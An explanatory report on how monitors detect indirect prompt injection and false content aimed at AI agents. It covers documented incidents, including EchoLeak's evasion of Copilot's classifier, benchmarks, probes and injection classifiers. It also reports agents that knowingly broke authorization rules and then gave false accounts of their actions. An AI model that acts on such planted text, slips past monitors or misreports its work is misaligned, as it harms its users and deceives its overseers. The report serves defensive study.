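# What a monitor must observe to detect attacks on the information an AI agent acts on

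## How can an attacker change what an AI agent acts on?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. The tools might search an inbox, open a web page, edit a file or send a payment, and the model chooses each step based on the text that earlier steps returned. Much of that text comes from strangers, and someone who can change it can change what the agent does, even without access to the model or its user.

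Companies that run agents can use a monitor, a separate program or model that watches the agent and raises an alarm, asks a person for approval or blocks an action. A monitor can only react to an attack that leaves traces in the evidence it reads. Attacks leave traces in different places, and some leave hardly any.

### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent in their company's accounts department to pay the October invoice from the paper supplier. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it produces its next step. At this point the context holds the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request.

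The model uses this to produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The first call searches the inbox for the supplier's name. The harness runs the search and appends the results to the context. The model processes the longer context and produces a second call, to open the invoice attached to one of the emails, and the harness appends the invoice's text. The third call goes to the payment tool, with an account number and an amount as arguments. After the harness appends the bank's confirmation, the model writes a short reply to the employee and the loop stops.

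The employee did not supply the account number. The agent copied it from a file, as the employee wanted. The file is external content, which is everything in the context that comes from neither the user nor the developer. An agent that refused to act on any external content could not pay an invoice.

A model processes the developer's rules, the employee's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The harness puts markers between the parts, and some developers train their models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. But the model learned this ranking from examples, and no code enforces it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Databases have a related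 weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by forcing the input into a fixed format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this fix doesn't work for natural language, because a legitimate email can take almost any form.

### Entry points

The most obvious ways for an attacker to reach an agent are emails and web pages. Anybody can send an email, and the owner of a web page can put text where no human visitor will see it. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) that about 70% of the planted instructions they collected were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as HTML comments and response headers.

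Attackers can also use documents that an assistant retrieves inside an organisation. Many assistants search a store of files for passages that match the user's question and paste the best matches into the context, so an attacker's document in that store can enter the context by resembling the question. Coding assistants load certain files in a software project as configuration, so a developer who copies a stranger's project also gives the assistant the stranger's configuration.

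An attacker can also use any other tool output to change what an agent acts on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and put text directly into the model's context.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. They describe what each tool does and when to use it, and they enter the model's context before any tool has run. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) distinguish between descriptions that are malicious from the start and tools that change after the user has approved them. One of their examples is a data-fetching tool whose description includes an instruction to first read a file of cloud passwords and pass its contents as an argument.

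Another route is memory, the notes an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. The Frontier Model Forum says an agent can carry a false premise forward indefinitely, long after the original source is gone. When several agents share a job, each reads the others' messages, so one agent can pass on an instruction it picked up from a web page.

### Planted instructions and false content

An attacker can use these entry points in two different ways. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in external content that the agent will read. Researchers demonstrated this in 2023 with hidden text on a web page that made a chatbot override its rules. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text returned by a tool that directs the agent to do a task the user never set.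 A line asking staff to bring a laptop to a meeting is an instruction but not an injection, because it doesn't give the agent a task. The definition also depends on what the user requested, so nobody could tell from the sentence "Transfer the deposit today" alone whether it is an attack or part of the user's task.

The second way is to supply false content, which states something untrue but contains no instruction. The agent still does the task it was given, but it acts on false information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, distinguishes information that influences an action from information that supports it. For example, a false note in the agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it.

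Four versions of the invoice task show how much this difference matters. In each, the attacker wants the company's money sent to the attacker's account.

1. **Case 1, an instruction in an email.** The attacker writes to the company and mentions the supplier's name, so the agent's search returns the message. It contains a line asking whoever handles invoices to settle an overdue balance first, by transfer to the attacker's account. The agent makes a payment that no employee requested.
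2. **Case 2, an altered invoice.** The attacker gets into the shared folder and replaces the bank details in the invoice file. The file contains no instruction. The agent pays the right amount to the right company name at the wrong account.
3. **Case 3, a changed tool description.** The payment tool's description, which the company approved months ago, has a new sentence: supplier payments go through a clearing account, whose number follows. The email and the invoice are genuine.
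4. **Case 4, a false note in memory.** In a session several weeks ago the agent processed a fraudulent email about the supplier's change of bank and saved the new account number as a note. Today's email, invoice and tool descriptions are all genuine, and the agent uses the number in the note because it appears to be an update.

In case 1, a monitor can find a suspicious sentence and an extra payment. In case 2 there is neither. A careful employee reading the same invoice would have paid the same account, and the model's internal computations may look normal too, since it is doing its job correctly. In case 3, a monitor that screens only tool outputs never reads the altered text. In case 4, the attack has two parts, so a monitor whose records begin with today's request finds only a note that the agent wrote itself.

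### Documented incidents

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security worked out how a single email from outside could make it leak them. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, its search pulled the email into the context next to internal documents. The instructions planted in the email then led Copilot to write an answer containing an image whose web address carried the sensitive data. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out without anyone clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral recount that the researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for such emails by wording theirs as an ordinary request to the human recipient. The researchers also added a line asking that the answer not mention the email.

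Reddy and Gujral call this the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is fair in the sense that it targeted a real product, but it has no known victims. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the flaw became public in June, and reported no exploitation against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

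The same paper describes a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with invisible instructions made the agent look for sensitive data in the user's inbox and then visit a web address that contained the data. Because the request came from the provider's servers, a company monitoring its own network and its employees' browsers might have found no trace of the theft.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a case in which every tool was trustworthy. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with a user's code repositories. Anyone may file an issue, a bug report or request, on a public repository. The researchers filed one with planted instructions, then had the repository's owner ask an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues. The agent fetched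 data from the owner's private repositories and published it in the public one, including the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. GitHub could not repair this alone, because its server had no bug. The agent software does ask the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users switch to "always allow" and stop looking. (Invariant Labs advertises its own scanner in the same post, and the repositories were demonstration copies.)

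Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's Slack messages, had a similar flaw in 2024. PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* describes how an attacker could extract data from private channels they had no access to by posting in a public channel. The victim did not need to be in the public channel. Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor's post appeared, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. SC Media describes a milder version of the attack, in which someone who already belongs to the same Slack workspace uses the assistant to deliver phishing links.

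### How often it happens

Demonstrations show little about how often attackers try this, and the best counts so far cover only the public web. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", had the Gemini model judge the intent of each hit, and checked the results by hand. Most hits were harmless, typically articles about prompt injection. The rest were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete a visitor's files, all crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives the rise only as a percentage, so it could reflect a small number of pages.

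Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of the same archive, 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches. Fewer than half were confirmed as injections, leaving 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were attempts to extract data. Thousands were defensive, such as text in which site owners forbade the reuse of personal information or asked a visitor to reveal that it is an AI.

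They also tested whether the planted text works. In 5,200 trials with 13 models that had to summarise a page, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. A summariser has no payment tool, so these figures measure how often models obeyed the planted text more than how much damage it could do.

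Both counts are lower bounds, because the teams searched only for known phrases and could not look inside private inboxes or company file stores. An email worded like the one that fooled Copilot would probably match none of those phrases. False content without instructions has no telltale phrase to search for, so nobody has counted it this way.

### What a monitor can read, and how to score it

An observation channel is one source of evidence that a monitor can read. There are five to compare:

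- the incoming content itself, which a content check tests before or after it enters the context;
- records of origin, kept in a provenance log that shows where each piece of context came from and which later actions used it;
- the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the context, from which a small classifier known as a probe can read one property;
- the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts;
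- the agent's actions, meaning its tool calls with their arguments and, one level down, the system calls its programs make to the operating system.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions work on all five. Some are already in use. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs to detect injections across many of its products.

Three measures recur in the experiments. Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags at its chosen threshold. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what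 the attacker wanted.

A monitor with a good AUROC can still be unusable, because harmless tool outputs far outnumber attacks. Suppose a detector screens a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks, and flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless outputs. It raises 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. If attacks are as rare as the eight pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, the same detector raises about 10,000 false alarms to catch seven or eight attacks. Engineers can reduce this problem by sending flagged cases to a slower, more careful check rather than to a person, but each check takes time and costs money.

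### AgentDojo

Many of the experiments on these channels use AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a text file, much like the invoice example. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test inserts the attacker's text at a marked place in the simulated data, for instance in the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulation to check, for example, whether the money was sent. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

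The first version had 629 such pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and the whole increase is in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 pairs to 560.

In 2024, the best agents fell for fewer than 25% of the attacks, and more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Those scores are now out of date. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the benchmark's fixed attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. The paper's own method, which generates new attack texts, succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in banking against the same model with a detector in place. Both figures are higher than the fixed attack achieved without a detector, so a low score against the fixed attack is weak evidence of safety. Success also depends on how much the user leaves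 open. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, the generated attacks succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the request left the action open and in 13.9% where it specified everything.

AgentDojo also has regularities that let a detector score well without recognizing attacks. Injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer, and each setting reuses a single attacker account. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only positions in the conversation and text lengths, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test built from AgentDojo runs.

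The larger gap is that every attack in AgentDojo is an instruction placed in application data, such as an email or a file, so the benchmark covers only case 1. A detector can get a perfect score without being tested on an altered invoice, a changed tool description or a false note from an earlier session.

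## Can watching the model reveal a change made outside it?

A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens in its context. If the same model receives the same tokens in two situations, its activations are the same, even if the situations differ in other ways. This limits what a monitor can learn from the activations about an attack that happened outside the model.

The altered invoice in case 2 shows the limit of watching the model. Suppose the invoice lists a new account number for the paper supplier. The supplier may have moved to a new bank, or it may have kept its old account and an attacker typed the new number into the file. The file is identical either way, character for character. An engineer who inspected every value inside the model would find no difference, because the bank's record of who owns the account never enters the computation.

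### The observability bound

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) states this limit as a lemma, the observability bound. An agent does the same task in two worlds that differ in one decisive fact but share the instructions, the tools and the random seed used to sample the model's words. At a step the paper calls the reveal, a tool returns a different result in each world. Before the reveal, every monitor of the context has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at telling the worlds apart.

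The proof follows the agent loop:

1. At the start, both contexts hold the same instructions, tool descriptions and request.
2. The same model with the same context and seed writes the same next step, so the agent makes the same tool call in both worlds.
3. The reveal has not happened yet, so the tool returns the same result in both worlds. The harness appends it to two identical contexts, which stay identical.
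4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the reveal.
5. A monitor computes its score from the context or from something the model computed out of the context, so the score is the same in both worlds. Every comparison is a tie, ties count half, and the AUROC is 0.5.

The shared seed only makes the argument easier to follow. With separate seeds, two particular runs may diverge, but each possible context still has the same probability in both worlds, so a monitor can't do better than guessing.

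In the tasks that Fayyazi and colleagues built, the reveal usually comes eventually. In case 2 it may never come, since the agent has no reason to look at any other record of the supplier's account. If it doesn't, the bound covers the whole run, including the payment. The bound applies to monitors of the agent's reasoning and actions as well as its activations, because the agent writes the same chain of thought and makes the same payment call in both worlds. A better probe or a larger model wouldn't help. A log of who last edited the file could differ between the worlds, but that log is not part of the context.

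### How much any channel can reveal

Most real comparisons are less exact than this, but a more general rule covers them. For any observation channel, let P(r) be the probability of reading r when there is an attack, and Q(r) its probability when there is none. A monitor is defined by which readings trigger its alarm. Its detection rate is the sum of P(r) over those readings, and its false-positive rate is the sum of Q(r) over the same readings, so the gap between the two rates is the sum of P(r) − Q(r).

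That sum is as large as possible when the monitor picks exactly the readings that are more likely under attack. Mathematicians call this maximum the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Therefore:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

A monitor that flips coins can't escape the rule, because it is only an average of monitors that don't.

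Suppose a channel classifies the layout of each invoice, with these invented frequencies:

| Layout | Genuine invoices | Altered invoices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Slightly off | 8% | 14% | +6 points |
| Clearly off | 2% | 6% | +4 points |

The positive differences add up to 10 points, so the total variation distance is 0.10. A monitor that flags everything except the usual layout catches 20% of the altered invoices but also flags 10% of the genuine ones. If it flags only the clearly odd ones, it catches 6% of the altered invoices and flags 2% of the genuine ones. No monitor that reads only this channel can flag altered invoices at a rate more than 10 points higher than genuine ones. The distance d also caps the AUROC at 0.5 + d − d²/2, which is 0.595 here.

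Processing the context can't increase the distance between the two distributions, so a probe or a second language model that works only from the context can at best preserve it.

The rule also shows where the observability bound is too pessimistic about case 2. The bound compares an altered invoice with a genuine one that has identical text. But altered invoices may still look unusual as a group, because every one has to show a new account number and suppliers rarely change banks. Suppose one genuine invoice in 500 shows a new number. A monitor that keeps a list of past account numbers and flags every new one would catch all the altered invoices, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

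But if only one invoice in 100,000 is fraudulent, the monitor flags about 200 honest changes of bank for each fraud. It can't rank the fraud above an honest change with the same text. The accounts department knows which invoices to check by phone, but it still has to make the calls. An attacker can also shrink the difference between fraudulent and honest invoices, for example by copying the supplier's usual template or by waiting until the supplier announces a new bank.

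### A test with matched tasks

Fayyazi and colleagues tested what happens before and after the reveal with CAPE-Bench, a set of simulated office and server tasks. Each of its 24 task templates has two versions, which differ in one fact that determines whether a critical action is authorized. In one template, the user wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and stopping one group of servers would achieve this. In both versions, a status page lists those servers as reserved for another team, but only one version allows stopping them. The tools act only on the simulated environment, which records whether the agent broke the rule.

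The team ran four open-weight models (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b) for more than 200,000 episodes in total. After reading the decisive fact, Gemma-4 took the forbidden action in 13% of episodes, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen in 2%.

The team trained linear probes on each model's activations to predict these violations. The harmless training cases included the same action in the version where it is allowed, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the type of action alone. For comparison, the team trained a text classifier on weighted word counts and asked a separate language model to judge the agent's history and chain of thought. They computed the AUROC within each model and task template, so a detector could not score higher by identifying the tasks that most often lead to violations.

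| What the monitor had to predict | Probe | Text classifier | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation before the fact is visible | 0.48–0.51 | not reported | not reported |
| A later violation, just after the fact appears | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| A violation at the decision, against all harmless actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| The same, against only the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
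| The same, against only the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |

The results measured before the fact becomes visible come from the development data. The other results come from fresh scenarios, though the chain-of-thought monitor scored only about a third of the cases.

The proof guarantees 0.5, so the figures of 0.48 to 0.51 mostly confirm that the two versions contained no other clue to tell them apart. The random seeds could have been such a clue, because the team had found that a probe could recover them from the activations in their plain form. So the team scrambled the seeds and balanced them across the two versions.

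Just after the fact appears, the probes score 0.58, which is slightly ahead of both text monitors but close to guessing. Once the agent starts writing its plan, the text classifier scores higher. Two actions before the violation, it reaches 0.71 against 0.66 for the probes, with the agent's other actions as the harmless cases. At the decision, after the agent has reasoned but before it writes the tool call, all three methods do well, and the chain-of-thought monitor slightly beat the probes on the cases that both scored. Text monitoring is also better than probing at separating a forbidden action from the same action with permission, which makes sense because the permission is written in the context.

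At the alarm threshold the team had set in advance, the probes flagged 84–98% of violations and 7–14% of authorized critical actions. They transferred only partly to new kinds of rules. When the team left one of the benchmark's eight rule families out of training, AUROC on that family averaged 0.81, compared with 0.90 for probes trained on all eight. It was 0.64 when the omitted family was limits on cost and service levels.

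The team also used the probes to stop violations. When a probe fired, the software regenerated the agent's turn with steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model away from violating. Steering once cut Gemma-4's violations at that turn from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the prevented violations happened anyway within the next six turns. A stricter policy worked better. It screened every action, steered at the first alarm and asked an approver at each later one. Over whole episodes, violations fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma-4, from 41% to 7% for Qwen, from 35% to 20% for Muse and from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss. The agents completed almost exactly as much authorized work as before. These episodes started just before an earlier violation, so the starting rates are high. The approver was simulated and applied the scenario's own permission rule, so it already had the right answer.

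Some agents also lied about what they had done. Across 1,081 episodes with a knowing violation, the final report was false in 70% of those where the agent asked for permission after acting, and in 8% of the rest. In a typical case, the owner refused the late request, and the agent then reported that it had been unable to act. Stopping the violation was the most reliable way to prevent the false report. In three of the models, the strict policy cut misreported violations from 9.6% to 1.1% of episodes.

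### Breaking a rule and being deceived

CAPE-Bench studies authorization, not attacks on the agent. Its agent breaks a rule it has read, whereas an agent under attack usually believes it is doing what the user wants.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested the same probes on AgentDojo, where the standard attack signs its planted instruction with the user's name. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless tool calls, the probes flagged only 7% of the calls gpt-oss made for the attacker and 9% of Gemma-4's, even though Gemma-4 had been told to ignore instructions in tool outputs. The attacker's calls tended to score lower than harmless calls to the same tool. The agents treated the planted text as the user's request, so if anything they were more confident that the action was allowed. gpt-oss's reasoning included a reason for doubt before only 2% of these calls.

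A planted instruction is visible in the context, so the observability bound doesn't rule out detecting it. Once refitted on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the probes flagged 88–89% of the attacker's calls at the same false-positive rate. On 68 other tasks, combining the refitted probes with the original steering cut attack success from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, without measurably harming performance on ordinary tasks. Both sets of tasks used AgentDojo's fixed attack wording, so the probes haven't been tested on new wordings. A section below covers probes trained specifically to detect injections.

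A third experiment comes closer to case 2. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, gpt-oss often broke the airline's policy because it had not checked whether an action was allowed. In two thirds of its forbidden cancellations, it had never looked up the reservation. As the team had predicted, their probes did not help. Violations occurred in 14.2% of episodes without the probes and 15.0% with them.

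### Fetching the fact before acting

Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that when the decisive fact isn't in the context, a monitor needs a second channel to fetch it before the action runs. They call this approach verify-before-act. For the invoice, the harness would pause the payment, look up the supplier's account number in a register that the attacker can't edit, and compare the numbers.

The lookup helps because its result differs between attacks and honest payments. Suppose the numbers on the invoice and in the register disagree in 99% of attacks, and in 3% of honest payments because the register is out of date. The total variation distance is then 0.96, even if the forged invoice looks perfect. If the attacker can also edit the register, they can make the numbers match as often as they do in honest payments, which brings the distance back to zero.

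The team built a monitor that combines a detector for knowing violations with a check that fetches the decisive fact. For Gemma-4, the detector read the agent's activations and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on knowing violations, and the check covered 99% of the violations committed before the agent had seen the fact. For gpt-oss, probes on its activations barely beat a placebo (0.78 against 0.76), so the team had Qwen read gpt-oss's transcripts instead, which gave 0.86. In live runs with gpt-oss, the combined monitor cut violations from 13.7% to 4.2%, but it also lowered task success by 4.6 percentage points, more than the limit the team had set in advance.

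A smaller experiment suggests that a fetched fact can change what the agent itself does. The team took transcripts of commercial models on the airline tasks, cut them off just before a forbidden action, and let the open models choose the next step. At 99 such points, gpt-oss broke the policy 40% of the time, Gemma-4 15% and Qwen 6%. When the team added a question about whether the action was allowed, along with the truthful answer that it wasn't, gpt-oss and Gemma-4 never broke the policy and Qwen broke it once. An accounts agent that saw a mismatch in the supplier's account number would probably stop as well, unless the attacker had also planted an explanation for the mismatch.

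### What activations add when the monitor has the text

If a monitor reads the model's full context, the model's activations can't add any facts about the world, because the model computes them from that context. The activations can still save the monitor computation and show how the model interpreted what it read.

In the CAPE-Bench study, a call to the chain-of-thought monitor took 33 seconds and used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. Scoring an action with the probe took less than a tenth of a second, nearly all of it spent rerunning the model to collect the activations. At the decision, a gate based on the chain-of-thought monitor prevented about as many violations as one based on the probes, so the probes' advantage there was mainly that they were faster and used less computation. That makes a probe suitable as a first filter before a slower check.

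It is harder to tell how much a monitor gains from observing the model's interpretation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that a monitor that reads the transcript and something else can beat a transcript-only monitor only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Anyone with the transcript can check whether an email contains a payment instruction. But the transcript doesn't settle whether the model took that instruction for the user's own wish, because that also depends on the model's weights, which the text doesn't determine. Someone who has both the text and the weights can rerun the model and recover the activations. A monitor that reads only activations may do worse than one that reads the text, because activations may not preserve every detail of the text.

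*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tested a question of this kind. Models had to accept or reject a proposed code change, and the tool output included a planted note claiming that a human had already approved it. For each change the model accepted, a monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected it without the note. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that the researchers switched on after the model had answered, so it could read everything the model had computed up to then. They trained other monitors on reruns of the same conversation with the prompt paraphrased, the chat formatting changed or a system prompt added.

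For Qwen3-14B, the monitor of the original run reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the three alternatives reached 0.88 to 0.93. For Gemma-4-12B, the original-run monitor reached 0.80 and the alternatives 0.74 to 0.79, while a simple score based on the model's confidence in its original answer did about as well, at 0.82. Across this task and another on flattery, access to the original run added at most 0.014 to the best alternative's AUROC. The benefit was larger in cases where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. All the alternatives used the same model's activations, so the experiment shows that a rerun is nearly as good as the original for monitoring, but gives little evidence about how a monitor that reads only text would compare. Oldfield and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which predictors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over those using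 text alone.

Activations might be more useful when an agent has a reason to keep something out of its writing. In part of the CAPE-Bench study, the prompt included a warning that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions. Activation probes then predicted false reports with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the chain-of-thought monitor. The trained text classifier reached 0.78, too close to the probes' score to tell which was better. The chain-of-thought monitor was better at detecting the violations themselves under the same pressure, flagging 96% of the violating turns compared with 85% for the probes.

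A probe returns a single score, and several groups are trying to extract more information from activations. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that writes an English description of an activation with one that tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In one experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the essay. The clues to the author's language must have been in the essay, because the activations came from it. The model had apparently detected them without being able to use them when asked directly. A stronger model might have found them in the essay.

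Describing every position in a long context takes a lot of computation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which positions to describe, using 4.7 million descriptions from tests on prompt injection and concealment. On three of four datasets, describing only 5% of the positions was nearly as likely to produce a description of the threat as describing all of them. Choosing positions by the structure of the chat usually worked better than choosing them by the model's computations.

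The descriptions can also be wrong in their details. Denamganaï tested one released autoencoder by using its reconstruction half to judge which description fits an activation. It picked the true description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the competing description differed by one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it picked the true one 60.2% of the time, and the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. This is one small test, and the single-claim comparison used 35 conversations. Anybody could check the false claims against the conversation, so a monitor with the text would not need the autoencoder to catch them. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model plans or intends.

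## How well can incoming content be screened for hidden instructions?

An indirect prompt injection reaches the agent as part of its context, so the earliest way to catch one is to screen the incoming content. The simplest check is a text classifier, which reads only the tool output. A language-model detector also reads the user's request. Causal tests need more access because they rerun the agent or trace its action back to the text that caused it.

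### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a small language model that produces a score instead of text. Developers train it on examples labelled as harmless or as injections. In an agent it works like this:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the harness holds back the output before the agent's model receives it.
2. The classifier computes a score between 0 and 1. Many classifiers accept only 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so the software either cuts off longer outputs or scores them in pieces and keeps the highest score.
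3. If the score crosses a threshold, usually 0.5, the harness drops the output or stops the task and asks a person.

A classifier needs only the content, so a company can add one without changing its agent. Classifiers can also be fast. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, measured 13 milliseconds per text for ProtectAI v2, a public classifier, and 6 milliseconds for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, with texts processed in batches.

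*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the classifiers it tested respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction. They could therefore miss a fraudulent request to an accounts department to pay a bill, because it may sound like a genuine one.

### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

Developers usually test classifiers on collections of prompts and documents, but an agent's tools often return records, lists and short confirmations. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on outputs of this kind. AgentDojo includes a sequence of tool calls that solves each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attacks, which gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks, all known to be harmless. The same procedure on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline, gave another 1,533.

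At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged anywhere from 0% to over 90% of these outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs. A harness that stops a task whenever the classifier flags one of the task's outputs would stop 69.1% of the tasks with no attacker involved. PIGuard, a classifier from 2025, flagged 29.5% of the outputs, which would stop 59.8% of the tasks under the same rule. It gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench.

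A second team got a similar result for ProtectAI v2 with live agents. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that ProtectAI v2 intervened in 61–65% of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, depending on the agent's model. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 78% to 41%.

A detector with a low false-positive rate on ordinary text may still raise many false alarms on agent outputs. Liu found that ProtectAI v2 wrongly flags only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Formatting causes some of the false positives on agent outputs. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to have many on τ-bench, so a company can learn a lot by running a detector on its own agents' harmless outputs.

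### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose a detector flags each harmless output with probability p, independently of the others. A task with ten tool calls finishes without an alarm with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so:

share of harmless tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| False-positive rate per output | Ten-call tasks stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% |
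| 30.1% | 97.2% |

A company willing to lose one harmless task in twenty therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per output.

Real outputs aren't independent. Several outputs in one task often come from the same tool in the same format, so a detector that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next, and the second false alarm doesn't stop any additional tasks. With ten outputs per task, a 1% false alarm rate would stop 1% of tasks if false alarms always affected all ten outputs in a task, and 10% if no task ever had more than one.

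In Liu's data, Prompt Guard 1 flags slightly more AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI v2 (31.9% against 30.1%) but would stop fewer tasks (53.6% against 69.1%), so its false alarms must be concentrated in fewer tasks. Tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. If false alarms were independent, Prompt Guard 1 would stop about 74% of tasks of that length. Part of the gap between 74% and 53.6% arises because tasks differ in length. Counting stopped tasks directly is safer than estimating them from the rate per output.

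### How many injections the classifiers catch

Liu then ran the same tool calls with attacks present. For AgentDojo, Liu used the benchmark's own attacks. For τ-bench, Liu inserted instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into product names, which a marketplace seller could write. A third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless cases in each test.

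| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged, default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false positives | τ-bench attacks caught at 1% | BIPIA attacks caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
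| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

ProtectAI v2 has an AUROC of 0.82 on the AgentDojo attacks and catches 58.6% of them at its default threshold. It catches almost none when its threshold is set to keep false alarms at 1%.

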